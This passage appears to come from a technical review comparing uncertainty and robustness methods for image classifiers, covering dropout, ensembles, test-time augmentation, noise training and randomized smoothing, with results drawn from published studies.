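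Lafage and colleagues tested a large vision transformer pretrained on 13 million photographs and then adapted to ImageNet. The plain network was already well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01. Test-time augmentation lowered its accuracy from 80.7% to 75.1% and raised the ECE to 0.24. With augmentation, rejecting the least confident 20% of images left an error rate of 25.4%, slightly higher than the 24.9% on all images, so the confidence was useless for rejection. A result this extreme suggests unsuitable alterations or a software fault more than a general weakness of augmentation, though Medeiros's medical classifiers also lost accuracy with augmentation. An ensemble of three transformers raised accuracy to 82.2% and lowered the error after rejection to 8.5%, from 9.8% for the plain network. The benchmark did not include dropout or weight noise for the transformer.

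*Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compared methods on CIFAR-10-C images corrupted with Gaussian noise, at three of the five severity levels. The ensemble was more accurate than MC dropout at the lightest level (84.96% against 82.95%), but dropout led at the middle level (43.89% against 43.03%) and the heaviest (17.22% against 15.87%). The paper suggests that training with missing features made the network more robust to noise. Dropout's leads are small and cover only one type of corruption. At the heaviest level, both methods had Brier scores above 1, worse than the 0.9 from giving every class the same probability.

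#### Dropout against augmentation in retinal images

In Maganti's comparison on retinal blood vessels, augmentation beat dropout at finding wrong pixels by 0.881 to 0.722, but a second table makes that result less decisive. In this table, which shows the effect of the number of passes, the same 30-pass dropout scores 0.838 and takes 1.42 seconds per image instead of 2.65. With 10 passes, dropout scores 0.836 and takes 0.47 seconds, compared with 0.86 seconds for augmentation. On those figures, augmentation still finds errors better, but the gap is about a quarter as large, and 10-pass dropout is faster.

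The score varied between 0.71 and 0.83 in cross-validation, when Maganti retrained the network on different parts of the 20 training images. The average suggests that these runs used dropout. Variation of that size could explain much of the difference between the tables. It is also unclear which method produced the results on photographs from other collections, because their segmentation score on the original collection matches the second set of dropout runs and not the augmentation runs.

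The rule for deferring pixels to a person also made a large difference. With one uncertainty threshold for all images, the main dropout run deferred 33% of pixels and reduced the error rate among the rest by 26.5%. Multiplying each pixel's uncertainty by how close its average probability was to 0.5 reduced the error rate by 48.8% while deferring only 10.9%. With the same rule, augmentation reduced it by 55.1% while deferring 12.1%, so most of dropout's apparent disadvantage disappeared. This suggests that the probability itself contained much of the useful information. But Maganti gave the ordinary network a score of 0.5, the value for random guessing, and apparently never tested how well that network's own softmax confidence would find the errors.

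### No common sweep for all three disturbances

None of these studies compares input noise, weight noise and dropout in one controlled corruption sweep. The 2019 benchmark tests dropout and learned weight noise under 16 corruptions, but not input noise. McClure and Kriegeskorte corrupted their test images with only one kind of noise, and Mi and colleagues mostly put the noise inside the network and tested regression.

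*VOLTA* (2026) lists other studies that come close to this comparison in its review of earlier work. Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022) compared how well ensembles, MC dropout, flipout and dropconnect separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty, and found ensembles best. Manivannan (2020) compared ensembles, variants of MC dropout and test-time augmentation on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other datasets. In medical imaging, *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tests ensembles on brain tumours and leaves dropout and augmentation for later work. It also cites QU-BraTS, an earlier benchmark on such images that found no method best overall.

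Dropout rates and pixel noise have no common scale. One way to compare them fairly is to set each to the level that lowers accuracy on clean held-out images by the same small amount, and to use the same trained network, number of passes and uncertainty score for both. Without such a test, claims that input noise is better or worse calibrated than dropout under corruption depend on comparing numbers from different networks and datasets.

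### What the extra passes cost and what they gain

The 2019 benchmark used 128 passes, far more than necessary. On blurred CIFAR-10 images, the Brier scores of MC dropout and learned weight noise improved with more passes, but only slightly after about five. More passes made almost no difference to the last-layer methods. For ensembles, five networks gave most of the benefit of 50. In Maganti's second table, going from five to ten dropout passes raised the area under the curve from 0.811 to 0.836, and another 20 passes added only 0.002.

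The table applies the compute and storage formulas of Ovadia and colleagues to five passes or five networks. One unit is the compute or storage that one ordinary network uses.

| Method | Computation per input | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network or temperature scaling | 1 | 1 |
| Last-layer dropout | Slightly more than 1 | 1 |
| MC dropout | 5 | 1 |
| Learned weight noise | 5 | 2 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 5 |

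Input noise with five passes would take the same computation as MC dropout with five passes. An ensemble takes no more computation per input than dropout with the same number of passes, but it requires training and storing five networks. The 2019 comparison gave dropout more test-time computation, with 128 passes against the ensemble's ten, and the ensemble still had better Brier scores on both sets of photographs.

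Temperature scaling captured much of dropout's calibration gain without any extra passes. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it achieved 84% of MC dropout's reduction in median ECE, and on ImageNet it achieved 51%. Dropout had a larger advantage on CIFAR-10 by the Brier score, with temperature scaling achieving only 43% of its improvement. For someone who already has a trained network, temperature scaling is therefore the baseline that five dropout passes have to beat, on both corrupted and clean inputs.

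## What the tests show about robustness, and what they do not

Papers use the word "robust" for at least three properties, and a classifier can have one of them without the others.

- Accuracy under corruption is the share of damaged inputs that the classifier still labels correctly.
- Calibration under corruption means that confidence falls in step with accuracy as the damage grows.
- Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs that someone has altered on purpose to cause an error. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define it as the share of clean inputs with no error within a set distance.

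A corruption sweep measures accuracy and calibration on inputs that are corrupted without regard to the classifier. It doesn't measure adversarial robustness, because an adversary searches for the change that does the most harm.

A classifier that ignores its input and gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated, and no attack can change its output, but it is right only one time in ten. Real networks can also have some of these properties without others. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) compared ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-C and under an attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.001 of its range, about a quarter of a grey level. Adversarial training means training on images altered to fool the network.

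| Training | Clean images | ImageNet-C | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 39.2% | 18.1% |
| With Gaussian noise | 75.3% | 49.4% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 29.1% | 58.5% |

The adversarially trained network kept 97% of its clean accuracy under attack, and the ordinary network kept 24%. On the corrupted images in ImageNet-C, the adversarially trained network kept 48% and the ordinary one kept 52%. The ordinary network also had higher absolute accuracy on ImageNet-C, but most of that gap comes from the adversarially trained network's lower accuracy on clean images.

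Ford and colleagues found a clearer case on MNIST, where clean accuracy was nearly equal. On clean digits, an adversarially trained network scored 98.4% and an ordinary network scored 99.2%. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the adversarially trained network fell to 78.2%, while the ordinary network scored 96.9%. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes but not large ones.

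Accuracy can also improve while calibration gets worse. Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Noise on Calibration and Generalisation of Neural Networks*, trained networks with various kinds of noise and tested them with a single forward pass without noise. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, training with dropout lowered the error rate from 59.5% to 56.6% but raised the ECE from 15.2% to 25.8%. On clean images it lowered the ECE from 16.9% to 12.2%, so results on clean images alone would have been misleading about calibration on corrupted ones.

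### Random damage and chosen damage

As explained earlier, the share of noisy copies that cross a linear boundary depends only on its distance in units of σ, so one can also work back from the error rate to the distance. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ causes an error with probability μ, the nearest error lies at a distance of

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which gives the value that a standard normal variable falls below with a given probability. Ford and colleagues work an example with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, which puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noise draw moves it by 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54. The classifier therefore survives 99% of random changes of length 5.54, yet a chosen change about 24 times shorter defeats it.

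Neural networks aren't linear, but most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images that Ford and colleagues examined fell close to the line that the formula gives for a linear model. They conclude that adversarial examples and errors in noise are two forms of the same problem. Rusak and colleagues disagree, since adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C in their tests. The disagreement is narrower than it seems, because the formula links adversarial robustness only to Gaussian noise, and ImageNet-C also contains fog, blur and compression.

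The formula also shows why a noise sweep can't replace an attack. For a linear classifier's nearest error to be at a distance of 0.5, its error rate under noise with σ = 0.1 would have to be about 3 in 10 million, which is too low to measure with a sweep over 10,000 images.

A noise test can still expose a false claim of robustness. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that were already known not to work against attacks, and none of them improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise either.

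### What noise in training does for accuracy

Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet with Gaussian noise, drawing the noise level for each image between 0 and 0.4. They then applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to the test images themselves, without the compression used in the published files. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five severities.

| Test corruption | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
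|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Shot noise | 38.7% | 67.5% |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 66.4% |
| Frosted glass | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| JPEG compression | 56.2% | 63.6% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

Average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 52.6% over the 11 corruptions other than Gaussian noise that could be run. About two thirds of that rise comes from shot and impulse noise, which resemble the training noise. Over the remaining nine, average accuracy rose three points, from 46.4% to 49.4%.

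The losses under low contrast were much worse on CIFAR-10. At the most severe contrast setting, an ordinary network scored 85.7%, an adversarially trained one 55.3%, and one trained with noise levels of up to 0.1 only 19.4%. A plausible reason is that training with noise makes a network less sensitive to small differences between pixels (a version of Bishop's result, described earlier), and at low contrast the object is visible only through such differences.

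The benefit of training on noise is limited even when the test images have the same kind of noise. On CIFAR-10 with a noise level of 0.15, a network reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images. Small changes to the noise can also remove most of the gain. The noise-trained Inception network scored 57% on the most severe Gaussian noise when Ford and colleagues generated the noise in memory, but 10% on the published JPEG files of the same corruption. Across all five severities, JPEG compression cut the network's advantage over ordinary training from 27.2 points to 3.7.

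Rusak and colleagues later got larger gains from the same idea. They started from a trained ResNet-50, added noise to only half of each batch, and tuned the noise level. A fixed level of 0.5 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1 worked best. Accuracy on the compressed ImageNet-C files rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. On the corruptions other than noise, it rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, compared with 45.2% when the level was drawn from a set of smaller values. The gain is probably slightly overstated, because they seem to have chosen the level by its accuracy on ImageNet-C itself.

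Training with Gaussian noise wasn't the best method for corruptions unlike noise. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of each training image, scored 50.4% on those corruptions. Rusak and colleagues also trained a small network to generate the noise that most confused the classifier. Combining that noise with training images redrawn in the style of paintings scored 50.6%, about the same as AugMix, but accuracy on clean images fell by two points.

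### What it does for calibration

Those accuracy figures don't show whether confidence became more trustworthy. Ferianc and colleagues measured both accuracy and how trustworthy the confidence was on test images with 19 kinds of corruption at five severities, and averaged the results over three training runs. The table shows results on the corrupted images, with settings tuned separately for each method.

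| Noise in training | CIFAR-10: error | CIFAR-10: ECE | CIFAR-100: error | CIFAR-100: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 12.7% | 59.5% | 15.2% |
| Gaussian noise on the input | 34.1% | 12.8% | 59.5% | 15.3% |
| Dropout | 30.9% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 25.8% |
| MixUp | 28.0% | 11.3% | 58.3% | 13.8% |

Gaussian input noise had almost no effect. This doesn't contradict Rusak and colleagues, who needed a noise level of 0.5, because the search only went up to 0.1. The pixel scales may differ, so the two levels may not be directly comparable.

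MixUp, which trains on weighted blends of two images and their labels, had the lowest ECE on both corrupted sets. But on clean CIFAR-10 images it raised the ECE from 5.4% to 11.0%. When Ferianc and colleagues reused the CIFAR-100 settings on a wider network, MixUp also raised the ECE on corrupted images, from 15.5% to 18.1%. No method consistently improved calibration under corruption after a change of network.

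Dropout's effect also depended on the data. On corrupted house numbers, with a small fully connected network, it cut the ECE from 18.3% to 7.8%. These results show that a network trained with dropout can start from much worse calibration than an ordinary one, but not what averaging many passes would have done, because dropout was used only in training.

A longer version of the study, *Navigating Noise* by Ferianc and Bohdal (2023), reports that AugMix and mild augmentation worked across vision tasks. It also stresses that improving accuracy and calibration together is hard.

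### Randomized smoothing

Input noise at test time can give a guarantee against small adversarial changes, provided that the user replaces the classifier's usual output with the class it predicts most often under noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a "smoothed" classifier from an ordinary one. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the ordinary classifier would predict most often if Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ were added to the input. Each noisy pass counts as one vote for its top class, regardless of its confidence.

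Nobody can compute the exact vote shares of a neural network, so the procedure estimates them.

1. Run a few noisy copies of the input (Cohen and colleagues used 100) and pick the most common class.
2. Run many fresh copies (they used 100,000) and count the votes for that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the class's true vote share, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high.
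4. If p is above 0.5, return the class with a certified radius of R = σ Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

A change to the input cannot alter the smoothed classifier's prediction if the change is shorter than R. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel.

If σ is 0.5, a lower bound of 0.9 gives Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.282 and a radius of 0.64, while a bound of 0.99 gives 2.326 and a radius of 1.16. The bound is lower than the observed share, so 900 votes out of 1,000 give a bound of about 0.87 and a radius of about 0.55.

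The proof looks for the worst case. Moving the input by a distance δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Among all classifiers that give the winning class at least a share p at the original input, the one that loses votes fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. That class's share then falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The share reaches one half when δ equals σ Φ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. This is the formula for the nearest error of a linear classifier again, now used as a guarantee for any classifier at all. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

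The number of passes limits the certified radius even when every vote agrees. At σ = 0.5, 100 unanimous passes certify a radius of 0.75, and 100,000 certify 1.91. Someone who runs 20 passes to estimate uncertainty could certify at most 0.27.

Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with the same noise they used for voting. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

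| Radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Adding more noise allows the classifier to be certified against larger changes, but it makes more mistakes on unaltered images. Certifying one image took 110 seconds, while predicting a class without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 passes. When only predicting, the classifier abstains if the top two classes are too close to separate statistically. At σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 passes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

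### What a certificate leaves open

The theorem's guarantee does not depend on the true label. If 99% of the noisy copies of a cat image are classified as "dog", the smoothed classifier certifies "dog". If a classifier gave every image the same label, every image would get the largest certified radius that the number of passes allows.

The vote share is also not the probability that the predicted label is correct. Suppose 1,000 images each get a lower bound of 0.99 on the vote share, and 700 of the predicted labels are correct. At σ = 0.5, all 1,000 get a radius of 1.16, including the 300 with wrong labels. Reading the bound as confidence would overstate accuracy by 29 percentage points. Like any other score, the vote share needs a calibration check on labelled data.

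The certified changes are also small compared with ordinary image corruption. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing every value by one grey level moves the image by 1.52, which is more than the certified radius of 1.16. Fog or a change in contrast moves it much further. A good certificate is therefore of little use for predicting most results in a corruption sweep, and doing well in a sweep does not certify the classifier.

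*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) also points out that the guarantee covers only the smoothed predictor, not the original. A user who certifies with 100,000 votes and then deploys the ordinary single pass has no guarantee about the deployed answers.

### Where smoothing stands in 2025 and 2026

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls randomized smoothing the state of the art for certifying large networks because it scales to them and works with any architecture. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions that go beyond small pixel changes to cover rotations and translations, changes to discrete inputs, and tampering with the training data.

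The amount of computation randomized smoothing needs has hardly changed. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, put the usual requirement at 10,000 to 100,000 passes per input. They also show that certified accuracy drops sharply if the network was trained only on clean images. So although the theorem holds for any classifier, smoothing a downloaded network usually provides little certified robustness.

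Lin and colleagues replace most of the passes with an approximate calculation of how the noise spreads through the network. They treat all but the last layer as linear near the input, then draw votes from a simple distribution fitted to the result. They report certification with nearly a tenth of the computation, and speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. They claim that the formal guarantee still holds, and give a theoretical justification. But the confidence bound is based on votes drawn from the fitted distribution, so by itself it doesn't cover errors in the approximation. Those errors could matter because the linear approximation assumes small noise, and a typical draw at σ = 0.5 moves a 224 × 224 image an L2 distance of about 194.

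*RRISE* (2026) takes another shortcut by training a second model to predict the certified radius in one pass. It reports certified accuracy close to that of the full procedure. This agreement over a test set makes the predicted radii useful for screening, but doesn't by itself guarantee the radius for any one input.

The main alternative to smoothing needs no sampling. If a network's output can change by at most K per unit of distance in the input, an output at margin m from the decision boundary cannot cross it when the input moves less than m/K. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, build networks in which K is 1 by design, so the guarantee is certain, whereas smoothing's holds with 99.9% confidence. Such networks used to be too small to do well on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues scaled them to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy over earlier networks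 of this type by up to eight percentage points at a radius of 1. Their method requires a special architecture, whereas smoothing can be applied to an existing network.

Certified accuracy can also understate how well a classifier withstands a particular attack. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that measured robustness exceeded certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes this to a conservative bound based on only 200 passes. Part of the gap arises because certified accuracy counts wrong answers and abstentions as failures, while measured robustness covers only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack.

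### Dropout uncertainty on adversarial inputs

A system could try to recognise and reject adversarial inputs instead of preventing errors on them. Using dropout for this relies on the hypothesis that altered images lie away from natural ones, in regions where the training data don't determine the network's output. If so, the thinned networks should disagree about these images. Smith and Gal cite three papers from 2017 that used dropout uncertainty to detect adversarial inputs, and a survey of defences that found failures in all of them, with dropout the only partial exception.

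Smith and Gal's own test on cats and dogs, described earlier, gives the idea moderate support. The unattacked photographs included some with random Gaussian noise, so a score that rose with any disturbance would have done badly. Against a strong attack that builds up momentum over several steps, mutual information scored 0.657 at the weaker setting and 0.661 at the stronger one, which means that an adversarial image had higher uncertainty than an unattacked one in about two of every three pairs. Against the weaker one-step attack, it scored 0.557, but this fell to 0.497, no better than guessing, when Smith and Gal counted only the images whose label had changed.

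In Smith and Gal's tests on this dataset, attacks changed the label more often with dropout on at test time than with it off, although they also write that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones. This was true for all six combinations of attack and strength. In one, the attack changed the label in 90.0% of cases with dropout on and 75.7% with it off. Dropout also lowered accuracy on these photographs, perhaps because the dropout rate was too high, so the comparison may be unfair to dropout.

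The holes in dropout's uncertainty, mentioned earlier, are a more basic problem. Smith and Gal compressed MNIST digits to two numbers, so that each point on a plane corresponded to an image, and measured the dropout network's mutual information at each point. Uncertainty was sensible near the real digits but had holes further out. They suggest that dropout samples only weights near one good setting, and that attacks can exploit the confident regions that remain. Pooling the passes of several separately trained dropout networks removed some of the holes, though they judged this by eye and left a proper test to later work.

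Detectors of this kind have failed against attackers who designed their attacks with the detector in mind. Low dropout uncertainty is therefore not evidence that an input has not been tampered with, even if the network's uncertainty rises reliably with blur or noise.
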